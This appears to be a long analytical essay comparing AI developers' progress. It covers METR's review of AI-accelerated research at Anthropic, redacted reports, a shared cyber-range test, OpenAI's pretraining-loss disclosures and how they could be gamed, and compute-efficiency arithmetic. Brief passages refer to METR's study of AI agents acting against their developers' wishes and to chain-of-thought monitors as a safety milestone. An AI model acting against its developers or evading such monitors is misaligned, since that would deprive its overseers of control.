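The judgement applies to well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and a gradable result. Infobae reports METR's warning that the index may exaggerate real improvement because it measures tasks that are easy to verify. METR's summary, which appears in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, also mentions signs of the opposite bias, with the AECI sometimes growing more slowly than the models' real-world effects.

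METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses, with a lot of uncertainty, that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on the share. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but now try far more. Another thought that hiring was probably the biggest factor.

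METR was told that AI mostly assists human researchers and does little of the important work alone. It saw no convincing evidence of a bottleneck that would take effect within 12 months. This is one of its less certain findings, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more data.

### Why the unreleased models mattered

The estimated acceleration rose as newer models were included. thezvi recalls that Anthropic's system card for Opus 5.5, published about six weeks before METR's report, put it at 1.5 times or more. The Haiku 5.5 card put it at about 1.7, and it reached 1.9 with the newest internal models.

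The unreleased models had less bearing on the size of the estimate than on whether Anthropic had made a single jump or was now improving at a faster rate. By Anthropic's figures, Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above a trend that had been rising by 13.6 points a year, which put it about five months ahead. Opus 4.7, which came out later, was only 1.0 point above the trend. Someone who saw only these two models could reasonably conclude that Mythos was an exception and that normal progress had resumed.

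If Mythos was a one-time jump, Anthropic's best model six months later should still be about 5.8 points above the old trend. If the pace of progress had doubled, the gap should have grown by another 6.8 points, to 12.6. Opus 4.7 couldn't show which had happened because Anthropic's staff already had a stronger model. According to Brinsa, the newer unreleased models made a lasting change in pace look more plausible than a one-time jump.

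For several months the public evidence was misleading, or at least much more ambiguous than the evidence inside the company, even though no one published a false score. Anthropic released a weaker model after a stronger one, and outsiders naturally read the series of releases as a record of its progress.

### Anthropic compared with everyone else

When METR includes models from all developers, the estimated acceleration is 1.4 times rather than 1.9. This could mean that Anthropic has sped up more than its rivals, or that it improved unusually slowly before October 2025, which would make its later pace look like a bigger change. METR cites the slow early growth as a reason it could be overestimating the acceleration.

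These readings have very different implications for who is ahead. In the following example, with invented numbers, Anthropic's rate nearly doubles because it started from a low base:

| | Points a year before October 2025 | Points a year after | Acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 11 | 21 | 1.9 times |
| All developers together | 15 | 21 | 1.4 times |

Anthropic's progress has accelerated more here, but it isn't improving any faster than the others. It used to improve more slowly than they did and now keeps pace. To show that Anthropic was pulling ahead, METR would need to find that its current rate is higher than the others', and the ratio of its new rate to its old rate can't show that.

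For this assessment, METR obtained internal scores only from Anthropic. If OpenAI or Google also had much better models than they had released, then 1.4 is too low and the comparison unfairly favors Anthropic. But they may have released their best models quickly, in which case they would have little hidden progress to add.

### What the public cannot check

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the published version. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether important findings depended on the redacted information. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what had been redacted.

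The public has METR's main conclusions and the estimates based on the AECI, but not the detailed description of METR's data or its analysis of particular bottlenecks. Outsiders therefore can't check METR's reasons for thinking that neither algorithms, computing power nor data will slow Anthropic down within a year. METR concedes that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal.

Anthropic told METR that it was removing confidential information that could accelerate other developers. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions more fully on X, as ETV Bharat reported. He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details of what is driving the speedup are commercially sensitive. He also argued that publishing them would risk giving others "a roadmap" for going faster, which would worsen the dangers that METR worries about.

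The argument is reasonable, but a company that only wanted to protect its business would say the same thing. Either way, it suggests that Anthropic thinks it knows something useful that at least some competitors don't, which is slight evidence of a technical lead. The evidence is slight because Anthropic can't see its rivals' research either, and a cautious company would hide a good method even if it suspected that others had already found it.

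thezvi thinks that METR is hinting at a stronger case than the one it was allowed to make. Perhaps, but METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that its own researchers were unsure how to put it together. The hidden pages may contain more doubt as well as more support. thezvi repeats a suggestion by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress should subpoena Anthropic, which would let some people outside the company read the whole report without handing it to competitors.

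### Two versions of the August risk report

METR also compared what Anthropic said publicly in August with what it wrote privately. In its public risk report, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa describes the private version as less certain. Its central estimate was just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it considered a true factor above two plausible.

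METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than the public report's "less than two". This is a fair point, because "less than two" was true of Anthropic's central estimate but a reader could easily have taken it to mean 1.3 or 1.5. ETV Bharat quotes METR as saying that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

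METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models of 15 July was low, and considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further after reading the acceleration report, writing that the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy seemed to have been crossed already.

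Anthropic and METR may disagree partly because they measured different things. Anthropic's statement was about how much AI sped up its research, while METR's estimate of a roughly twofold speedup covers every cause of faster progress. If AI accounts for 80% of the extra speed, AI alone raises the pace to about 1.8 times the old rate. Anthropic's August statement could therefore still have been strictly correct on METR's October figures, but only just, and the range of uncertainty extends well above two.

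In its original review of the previous edition, the February risk report, METR (2026) criticised a staff survey for its small sample and coarse answer options. It also noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR still agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, because other evidence had since appeared, including METR's own tests. It expected Anthropic to correct the public version of the report.

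Both reviews caught things that an ordinary reader could not have. The August case is more relevant to judging who leads, because the company's description of its progress was accurate but made that progress seem smaller than it was. Anthropic's description of Model 2 as "somewhat more capable" came from the same report. The August case doesn't establish that this phrase is also an understatement, but Model 2 may be more capable than the phrase suggests.

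### Why access to one company doesn't produce a ranking

An assessment like METR's can establish only one of the two internal dates needed to measure a technical lead. For example, it might show that Anthropic reached a certain level in August. Anthropic would be a month behind if OpenAI had an equally good model internally in July, but four months ahead if OpenAI first had one in December.

Knowing one company's internal date still puts an upper limit on its lead. If OpenAI releases a model at that level in November, it must have had the model by then, so Anthropic's technical lead is at most three months. The date doesn't give a lower limit, because OpenAI may have had the model long before releasing it. Deep access to one company can therefore show that its lead is smaller than it claims, but can't show that it has a lead.

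The rate of progress has the same problem. If research at OpenAI and Google has also doubled in speed, the gap between the companies in months would shrink even if the gap in capability stayed the same.

### The same test for rival models

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, offers a better basis for comparison because it gives models from different developers the same 32-step task on a simulated computer network. Its results cover both Mythos Preview, which ordinary customers could not use, and a model from OpenAI.

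The last column gives the exact 95% interval for each model's true success rate, calculated from the ten runs alone.

| Model | Runs finished | Plausible success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |

GPT-5.5 did as well as the version of Mythos Preview that the institute tested in April. This counts against the view that Anthropic had a long lead in cybersecurity. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, Logan Graham thought competitors were 6 to 18 months from releasing models like it. GPT-5.5 was on sale by mid-June at the latest, about ten weeks after the announcement, so on this test his estimate looks much too long.

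Ten runs are too few to support more than that. As the intervals show, two models with the same score could have quite different true success rates. The later version of Mythos Preview is probably better than the earlier one, but the improvement from three finished runs to six is weak evidence for it. If the two versions were equally good and nine of their 20 runs succeeded, chance alone would produce a gap of three or more between them about 37% of the time.

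The later version's result also makes it harder to choose which Claude to compare with GPT-5.5. Mythos Preview was a series of models under one name, and Anthropic kept working on it. The April version ties with GPT-5.5, while the later one leads by an uncertain margin. A fair comparison would use the versions that each company's staff had on the same day.

Even then, the institute can test only the models it has access to, so a tie between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 doesn't show whether OpenAI had kept a stronger model to itself. A network range also measures only one field. Anthropic's April scores suggested that Mythos Preview also had a large advantage in repairing software, and GPT-5.5 could have finished just as many runs on the range without matching that advantage.

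Evaluators are also running out of tests that are hard enough. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present METR's evaluations of public models on abilities relevant to AI research. They add in the full title that these abilities are getting harder to measure. If two models solve nearly every problem on the same test, evaluators can't use it to tell which is more capable, however carefully they control the conditions.

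### Looking inside several companies at once

METR has already examined internal models from several developers together. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot exercise described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, with an assessment window from 16 February to 16 March. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models at the time. METR says that, apart from what the report explicitly notes, none of the companies redacted anything important to the report's conclusions. This contrasts sharply with the November assessment of Anthropic.

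METR's pilot examined the risk that AI agents inside these companies might act against their developers' wishes, and METR did not set out to rank the companies. But the same arrangement could provide the direct comparison missing from the Anthropic assessment. Anthropic's staff first used Mythos Preview on 24 February, eight days after the window opened. An evaluator with access to all four companies that day could have run the same tests on each company's best internal model and seen who was ahead.

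In the pilot, METR had access to models from four companies for a short period, which allowed it to compare them at one moment. For the November assessment, it had years of records from a single company, which are better suited to measuring speed. To learn which developer is best placed to produce the next model, an evaluator would need records like these from more than one company.

### The pledges to admit embedded evaluators

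On 12 September, while METR was still working at Anthropic, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to improve AI more slowly. As part of this, he proposed embedding outside evaluators in the leading AI companies and named METR as a suitable candidate. Altman said he also supported independent evaluators with employee-like access.

McCandlish wrote that work on METR's November report began well before Anthropic's pledge to host embedded evaluators and was separate from it, though he called the report a good illustration of why such evaluators are a good idea. In early November, the arrangement was still a commitment by Anthropic and a statement of support from OpenAI, and the strongest outside evidence about either company came from a one-off project that Anthropic had invited. McCandlish also promised that within weeks Anthropic would publish its own analysis of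 how fast it is progressing, including where it stands against its Responsible Scaling Policy.

How much embedded evaluators could say about who leads would depend on the terms of their access. If each company admits a different evaluator and keeps the right to redact, the public could end up with two reports like METR's that nobody can compare. If one evaluator works at both companies, it could give their internal models the same tests and record when each company's staff first had a model that passed. It could then publish the difference in months without describing any research method. The companies might still object, because that difference is a commercial secret, and the company that is behind would have the most to lose.

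## Pretraining loss as a measure of the underlying model

Harnesses, effort settings, safeguards and release dates all affect a model's ranking, but not its pretraining loss. Pretraining loss is the average error of a base model (one that has been pretrained but not post-trained) in predicting the next token of text it did not see in training. A developer can measure it as soon as pretraining ends, even if it never releases a product built on the model.

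On 22 November 2026 OpenAI published loss figures for its base models from GPT-3.5 onwards, including one it hadn't released. Pachocki wants other developers to publish the same measure. If they all measured it the same way, outsiders could see who had the best base model without waiting for a release.

### How loss and perplexity work

A language model gives a probability to every token that could come next. To measure its loss, a tester runs it through held-out text, which the developer has kept out of the training data, and records the probability p that the model gave to each token that actually followed. For a text of N tokens,

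loss = −(1/N) × [ln p(token 1) + ln p(token 2) + … + ln p(token N)]

where each p depends on the tokens before it. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss:

perplexity = e^loss

A model that predicted every token with certainty would have a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1. HeadTopics' *OpenAIがAIの進化を測る内部指標「パープレキシティ」を公開* gives the example of a model that always narrows the next token down to ten equally likely candidates. Its perplexity is 10, which corresponds to a loss of about 2.3.

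A few hard tokens usually account for most of the loss. Suppose a model gives the right token a 90% chance three times and a 5% chance the fourth time. Its average loss is 0.83, and about nine-tenths of that comes from the fourth token. If a better model gives that token a 10% chance, the average falls to 0.65, even though the model is no better at the other three. Code has many easy tokens, such as closing brackets and repeated variable names, and some hard ones that depend on what the programmer was trying to do. A small fall in the average loss can therefore come from a large improvement on the tokens that require understanding.

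According to a summary by Weights & Biases, which sells software for tracking training runs, the OpenAI team that trained GPT-4.5 preferred pretraining loss to benchmarks of particular tasks because a model that predicts unseen text well must have learned structure from its training data.

### OpenAI's figures

The test text is a fixed snapshot of OpenAI's own code, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. Private code is a sensible choice because a model is unlikely to have memorised it from the public web. But it covers only one kind of text, and Pachocki concedes that loss on code is a weak guide to how capable early models, including GPT-2 and GPT-3, were overall. The test set is also small, as OpenAI admits and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out. (Mowshowitz is the blogger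 thezvi.)

The table converts the published losses into perplexities, assuming OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual. The fourth column, 1 divided by the perplexity, is the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the correct tokens.

| Base model | Loss | Perplexity | Average chance given to the right token | Ability that OpenAI links to this level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.7 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
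| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.5 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| A later model | about 0.76 | 2.1 | 47% | Groundbreaking results on open mathematics problems |
| Models still to come | 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 | 50% to 51% | Unknown |

The mathematical results came suddenly. OpenAI had been giving its models open problems for over a year, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. After it upgraded to the model with a loss of about 0.76, answers to long-standing questions appeared one after another in a single Slack thread. Pachocki expects further abilities to emerge at losses between 0.68 and 0.70 but doesn't know what they will be.

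OpenAI matched these abilities to loss levels only after the abilities had appeared. Pachocki stresses that nobody could have been sure beforehand that they would appear at those levels, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI development, said the same more bluntly. So a developer that learns its rival has reached a loss of 0.70 knows that the rival has a better predictor, but not what the predictor can do.

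### Flat until late 2025, then a steep fall

Mowshowitz reads the chart as showing little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. He concludes that OpenAI's progress in those years came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models. The exception was GPT-4.5, a larger model that scored about as well as the much later GPT-5.5.

OpenAI's o1, o3 and GPT-5 all topped the Epoch Capabilities Index during the flat stretch. If Mowshowitz is right, their base models were hardly better than GPT-4 at predicting code, so a ranking by loss would have missed nearly all of that progress. Mint's *Explained* reproduces Pachocki's admission that chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before answering, greatly increases what the model can do without lowering its loss. A company with the lowest loss could still be behind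 a rival that is better at post-training.

OpenAI may also have made some progress in pretraining during the flat stretch. The chart wouldn't show research improvements that let it reach the same loss with a smaller model that was cheaper to run.

Pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3. Mowshowitz describes a huge leap from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2, and a further gap between GPT-6.2 and the next internal model. OpenAI's own measurements therefore show that it has a better base model than any it has sold. Pretraining loss is more informative than a phrase such as "significantly more capable" because it puts the internal model on the same scale as the released ones. But OpenAI isn't necessarily holding back a better product that is ready for release. It shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of the model's behaviour, which pretraining loss doesn't measure.

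OpenAI attributes the steep fall in 2026 mainly to long-term investment in research and computing, and only partly to automation, though AI contributed meaningfully to the design of its latest models. OpenAI doesn't separate the effects of research and computing, so it is unclear how much of the improvement a rival with the same chips could have matched. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, speaking personally, prefers loss to training compute as a measure because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently. Loss captures those gains, but it also falls when a developer uses more chips.

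### Whether the shape of the curve is real

The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the graph is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible. It could happen in at least three ways, some more plausible than others.

Chance is the least likely explanation. If the loss on individual tokens had a standard deviation of 1.5 and the test had only 10,000 independent tokens, the standard error of the average would be 0.015, a tenth of the fall from GPT-4's 0.91 to 0.76. Tokens in the same file are related, so the real error would be larger, but every model was tested on the same text, so part of the error cancels when models are compared.

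A change of tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens, is a more serious possibility. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for its switch from the cl100k tokeniser, used for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, to o200k, which OpenAI confirms it used for GPT-4o and o4-mini. The newer tokeniser has about twice as many tokens to choose from, so it tends to split the same text into fewer of them. If it produced 5% fewer tokens for the test code, a model as good as GPT-4 would score 0.96 per token instead of 0.91. A later model that scored 0.91 would then have improved by about 5%, and the flat stretch would understate that improvement.

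The same mistake could explain the fall in 2026 only if OpenAI had changed tokenisers again, in the opposite direction. For the loss to fall from 0.91 to 0.76 without any improvement in the model, the new tokeniser would have had to split the code into about 20% more tokens. OpenAI would also have had to overlook this in a measure it uses to guide its research.

The third possibility is a change in the training data. A developer that trains on more code will usually get a lower loss on code, whether or not its model gets better at anything else. And if AI agents wrote part of the test code, models trained on similar AI-written code might predict it unusually well. Either effect could exaggerate the fall in loss. In the first case the improvement on code would still be real, but it would be a poor guide to general ability. Measuring loss on several other kinds of text would help show whether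 the training data explains the fall.

### Why a lower loss per token can mean a worse model

Comparing developers is harder than comparing one company's models, because each developer has its own tokeniser. The following invented example gives two models the same 1,000 bytes of text:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens in the text | 250 | 300 |
| Loss per token | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Total loss | 200 | 210 |
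| Loss per byte | 0.200 | 0.210 |

B has a lower loss per token than A but is worse at predicting the text. Its tokeniser cuts the text into shorter pieces, and the end of a word is often easy to guess once the model has seen the beginning. These easy guesses lower B's average loss without making it a better model. B would need a loss per token below 0.667 to beat A.

This could affect a comparison between OpenAI and Anthropic. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI does. Anthropic's models would therefore have a lower loss per token than equally good models from OpenAI. If both companies agreed to stop training at the same loss per token, Anthropic would have to stop with a weaker model. In the example, a limit of 0.70 per token would stop B at a loss of 0.210 per byte but let A continue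 to 0.175.

Three OpenAI employees replied that the company wasn't making a specific proposal and that adjusting for tokenisers isn't hard. They are right about the arithmetic. A tester only has to divide the total loss by the number of bytes, which doesn't depend on the tokeniser. Researchers often express the result in bits:

bits per byte = (loss per token × number of tokens) / (number of bytes × ln 2)

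A scores 0.289 by this formula, and B scores 0.303. Skeptric's *Measuring a Language Model* (2024) says such measures work for any model that predicts the next token, whatever its architecture. But Davidmanheim's complaint is partly about fairness. He thinks a company that sincerely wants a common rule shouldn't leave its competitors to explain why the rule needs correcting.

### Microsoft's figure on the same test

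Few other developers have reported a figure, but Microsoft has. Its AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, supported OpenAI's initiative and reported that MAI-2 Base had a loss of 0.819 on the same test data, close to that of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model, according to HeadTopics. He also cautioned that different labs' scores are not directly comparable, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*.

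The caution is justified, because a modest difference between tokenisers could change the conclusion about which company had the better base model. If Microsoft's tokeniser split the code into 5% more tokens than OpenAI's and nobody corrected for it, MAI-2's equivalent score on OpenAI's scale would be 0.86, well behind Sol. If it produced 5% fewer tokens, the equivalent score would be 0.78, well ahead.

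The test also uses OpenAI's code, which probably favours OpenAI's models. They may have been trained on other code by the same engineers, or on code in the same style, so Microsoft's model could be just as good at programming in general and still get a higher loss.

Even if the two base models tied in a perfectly fair comparison, the result wouldn't show how many months OpenAI's technical lead was. OpenAI had Sol's base model by June 2026, when GPT-5.6 went to its first outside partners, and Microsoft had MAI-2 Base by late November. Either company could have finished pretraining much earlier, so OpenAI's lead could be shorter or longer than the five months between these dates.

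### The unknown floor

No model can reach zero loss, because real text isn't fully predictable. Two good programmers might choose different names for the same variable, and nothing earlier in the file determines which name comes next. This uncertainty sets a minimum loss, but nobody knows what it is for OpenAI's test.

A higher floor makes the same difference in loss a larger share of the avoidable error, though it doesn't change which model has the lower loss. Going from GPT-4's 0.91 to 0.76 would remove about a quarter of the avoidable error if the floor is 0.30, and almost half if it is 0.60. OpenAI expects progress to look slower as models approach the floor, while each small gain represents a larger increase in intelligence. If so, a lead of 0.02 near the floor could matter more than a lead of 0.05 did in 2023.

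A model that predicts text better also isn't always more truthful, because it can lower its loss by predicting mistakes that people often repeat. PYMNTS cites Google DeepMind researchers as saying that a low score does not prove accuracy.

### Support, limits and gaming

People who want AI companies to be more open welcomed the disclosure. Ajeya Cotra of METR called perplexity a natural metric to track and said she hoped other companies would follow. Mowshowitz called on Anthropic, Google and others to publish their own scores. At first, he would accept figures comparable only within one company's series of models. These would show whether each company was speeding up but not which was ahead.

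Anthropic may already have shown its figures to METR. Nathan Calvin strongly suspects that METR's unredacted report contains equivalent scores for Anthropic's models, because they would have been an obvious thing to examine. He says he has no private information. If he is right, METR has seen both companies' curves, but to compare them it would still need to correct for their different tests and tokenisers.

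Pachocki proposes using loss to set common limits as well as to track progress. Developers would not cross these limits, which would be based on perplexity and other measurements, until they were better at understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. One possible milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* relays a Reuters report that the proposal doesn't specify how anyone would measure the milestone or who would verify it.

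Zach Stein-Perlman objected in a comment on Davidmanheim's post that a developer could easily raise its model's loss while barely reducing the abilities the developer cares about, and that a limit on pretraining loss would leave post-training unrestricted. Davidmanheim replied that perplexity is harder to game than most plausible alternatives, but agreed that a developer could game it fairly trivially by sabotaging its model on a known dataset.

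A company's incentive to misstate its loss depends on how the figure is used. A company that faces a limit wants its loss to look high so that it can keep training, while one trying to impress investors wants it to look low, and can lower it by training on text that resembles the test. If the same published figure were used for both purposes, it would be hard to guess which way any bias ran.

### What a comparable test would need

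A fair comparison would start with text that no developer had trained on, which in practice means text written after all the models' training data ends and kept secret by the evaluator. It should include prose, scientific writing and several human languages as well as code, because a model that fits one kind of text well can fit another badly. People should have written most of it, since a model may be better at predicting text generated by its own developer's models.

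The evaluator would then run each company's base model on the same bytes and give each model the same amount of preceding text, because a model given a whole program has an advantage over one given only the last few lines. This would require more than ordinary customer access, since customers get models that have already gone through post-training. The evaluator would report loss per byte for each kind of text, with an uncertainty interval.

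To work out from the results how long a lead one company has, the evaluator would also need to know when each company finished pretraining each model. Knowing how much compute each company had used would help show whether the leader got ahead through better research or more chips.

The evaluator would still have to test the finished internal models on actual tasks, because a company two months behind in pretraining could more than make up for it in post-training.

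## Compute, research efficiency and the speed of catching up

A developer can lower its pretraining loss with better methods or with more chips, and it can gain a technical lead in the same two ways. Researchers combine them in one quantity:

effective compute = training compute × research efficiency

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations in a training run, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) estimates it as six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network) times the number of training tokens. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10^24 FLOP. Research efficiency is how much capability a developer gets from a given amount of training compute. If developer B needs three times as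 much compute as developer A to train an equally good model, A's research efficiency is three times B's.

### Turning an efficiency advantage into months

Research efficiency improves every year, so an advantage in efficiency corresponds to a length of time. If efficiency grows by a factor g each year, then

months of research = 12 × ln(efficiency ratio) / ln(g)

If A has a threefold advantage in efficiency, B's researchers would need 12 months to reach A's present efficiency with efficiency growing threefold a year, or about 7 months with sixfold growth.

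A's technical lead is shorter than that, because B also gets more chips while its researchers catch up. If training compute grows by a factor h each year,

technical lead in months = 12 × ln(effective compute ratio) / (ln(g) + ln(h))

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) cites an estimate that the training compute of notable models has grown 4.1-fold a year. If compute keeps growing at that rate, and A and B have equal compute but A is three times as efficient, A's technical lead is about 5 months if efficiency grows threefold a year and about 4 months if it grows sixfold.

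More compute can also outweigh better research. Suppose A is three times as efficient as B, but B has twice as much compute. A then has 1.5 times B's effective compute and, with threefold efficiency growth, leads by about two months. If B instead has four times A's compute, B leads by a little over one month, although its research is a year behind.

### How fast efficiency grows

The published estimates of g differ by a factor of three, and their margins of error are even wider. The last two columns show what a threefold efficiency advantage amounts to at each estimated rate.

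| Estimate | Efficiency growth per year | Months of research | Technical lead if compute grows 4.1-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024), cited by *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | 2.8 times | 12.7 | 5.4 months |
| From the length of tasks that models can complete | 3.5 times | 10.5 | 4.9 months |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, most capable models | 6 times | 7.4 | 4.1 months |
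| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, most efficient models | 9 times | 6.0 | 3.7 months |

The sixfold estimate comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind Epoch's index. It models capability as k × ln(training compute) + b, where b represents the quality of a developer's methods. To find k, the researchers compared models of different sizes within one family, such as Meta's Llama 2, because these models share a training recipe. k averaged 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

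The least certain number is k, the factor by which efficiency grows each year, because the researchers could estimate it from only three model families. Their estimates are 5 for Llama, 4 for Llama 2 and 20 for Llama 3.1. They distrust the last figure but had no strong reason to exclude it, and their range for k runs from 1 to 50. At 50, B could make up a threefold advantage with less than four months of research. B would never catch up by research alone if k were 1, because efficiency wouldn't be growing at all.

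The 3.5-fold estimate from *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) covers post-training, which the older estimate by Ho and colleagues leaves out. But its figure for the effect of compute comes from just two model families, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1.

Efficiency may itself depend on compute. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, many measured gains in efficiency may come from larger training runs rather than from many new methods. A few innovations save much more compute in large runs than in small ones, chiefly the switch from LSTMs, an older kind of network, to the transformers that developers use today. The savings from many others depend little on the size of the run. A developer with few chips would therefore gain less from an innovation like the transformer than a rival with many, and could copy that rival's methods exactly and still have lower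 measured efficiency.

I would not put much weight on any single rate, but the values in the last column of the table are close together. Because compute has grown so quickly, a threefold efficiency advantage gives a technical lead of roughly four or five months under all four central estimates.

### Whether compute predicts the leader

Mertens and colleagues tested how far compute explains performance in 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They related each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam, to its training compute, release period and developer, and attributed whatever these didn't explain to the individual model. A tenfold increase in compute raises the log-odds of a correct answer by 0.79, which takes a model from 50% to about 69% accuracy.

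The paper attributes 80–90% of performance at the frontier to compute. The log-odds rose by 2.5 between Llama 2 70B, the best model in the paper's first period, and GPT-4.5, the best in its last. Compute alone would have added 2.9. Progress shared by all developers added 0.7 and the switch from Meta to OpenAI added 0.3, but GPT-4.5 was less efficient than is usual for OpenAI's models, which subtracted 1.3.

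This is good evidence that the best model of 2025 beat the best model of 2023 mainly because it used far more compute. It is much weaker evidence about why one developer's model beats another's in the same month. If every leading developer increases its compute a hundredfold, the increase explains nearly all of their progress but not why one is ahead of another.

Starting from Llama 2 also makes compute look more important. GPT-4 came out in the same period, and Epoch AI estimates that it used 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, about 26 times as much as Llama 2. The growth in compute from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 would be about 190-fold, compared with the 5,000-fold growth in the paper. The paper also takes its compute figures for closed models such as GPT-4.5 from a third-party website, LifeArchitect.AI. When the researchers repeated the analysis without those models, compute was still the largest factor.

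The estimates of individual companies' efficiency are too imprecise to rank the leaders. OpenAI is an estimated 10 times as efficient as small developers, Anthropic 9 times and xAI 13 times, but the standard errors are nearly as large as the effects. Nvidia and Microsoft have the highest estimates, at about 60 times, which is mostly a sign that making small models efficiently is a different skill from building the best model. Efficiency also varies within a company. After allowing for developer and date, Mertens and colleagues find that models at the 90th percentile are 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th.

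Their data stop in March 2025 and exclude reasoning models, which is where compute stops predicting the order so well. Epoch's figures for some later models show this:

| Model | Developer | Release | Training compute (10^24 FLOP) | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | February 2025 | 33 | 142.0 |
| Grok 4 | xAI | July 2025 | 500 | 147.4 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | August 2025 | 66 | 150.0 |
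| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot | January 2026 | 5.8 | 148.2 |

Grok 4 has Epoch's largest compute estimate for a 2025 model, and it scored slightly higher than OpenAI's o3. GPT-5 came out four weeks later and scored 2.6 points higher than Grok 4 with less than a seventh of the compute. If these figures are right, OpenAI's research efficiency was at least 7.6 times xAI's. That advantage is equivalent to 14 months of research if efficiency grows sixfold a year, or 22 months if it grows threefold, and xAI made up for nearly all of it by using more compute. But Epoch labels both compute estimates "speculative". If Grok 4's were two or three times too high and GPT-5's too low by the same factor, most of the difference in efficiency would disappear.

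OpenAI probably also used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, which it had released about five months earlier. The estimate for GPT-4.5 in Mertens and colleagues' data is about 60 times Epoch's estimate for GPT-5. The true ratio may be far smaller, since the estimates come from different people, but only a very large error would reverse the order. On the scale in the *Rosetta Stone* paper, GPT-5 was still better than GPT-4.5 by about a year's worth of frontier progress. OpenAI gained more from reasoning and post-training than it had from the extra compute in GPT-4.5.

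Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, is a more extreme case. Released six and a half months after Grok 4, it scored slightly higher with about one eighty-sixth of the compute. No plausible rate of efficiency growth explains such a large reduction so quickly. xAI may have used its compute poorly, Epoch's estimate for Grok 4 may be too high, or Moonshot may have benefited from other companies' models.

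Meta is harder to assess because Epoch gives no compute figure for its recent models. After years of heavy spending on data centres, Meta released Muse Spark in April 2026 with an ECI of 155.1, compared with 157.7 for GPT-5.4 Pro, released in March. The gap equals about ten weeks of progress at Epoch's usual rate and is well within the uncertainty of the scores. Spending on this scale seems to be enough to get a developer close to the front, but GPT-5 still beat Grok 4, and Muse Spark did not take first place.

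The size of a company's data centres is an even rougher guide than training compute, because the same chips can be used to serve customers, run experiments or train the next model, and outsiders rarely know the proportions. Past releases also affect how much compute a company has. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, notes that more revenue means more money for compute, and puts Anthropic's revenue growth at about tenfold a year and OpenAI's at three- to fourfold. A developer that gains a public lead by releasing early can therefore use the revenue to buy more chips, and later gain a technical lead.

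### What is missing for 2026

No good compute estimates exist for the leading closed models of 2026, so outsiders can't compare their compute as they can for GPT-5 and Grok 4. Epoch's table has no figure for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, among others.

METR found that faster growth in training compute did not cause Anthropic's recent acceleration, according to The Indian Express. Compute could still have contributed as much to each year's progress as before, if it kept growing at its old rate and something else caused the acceleration.

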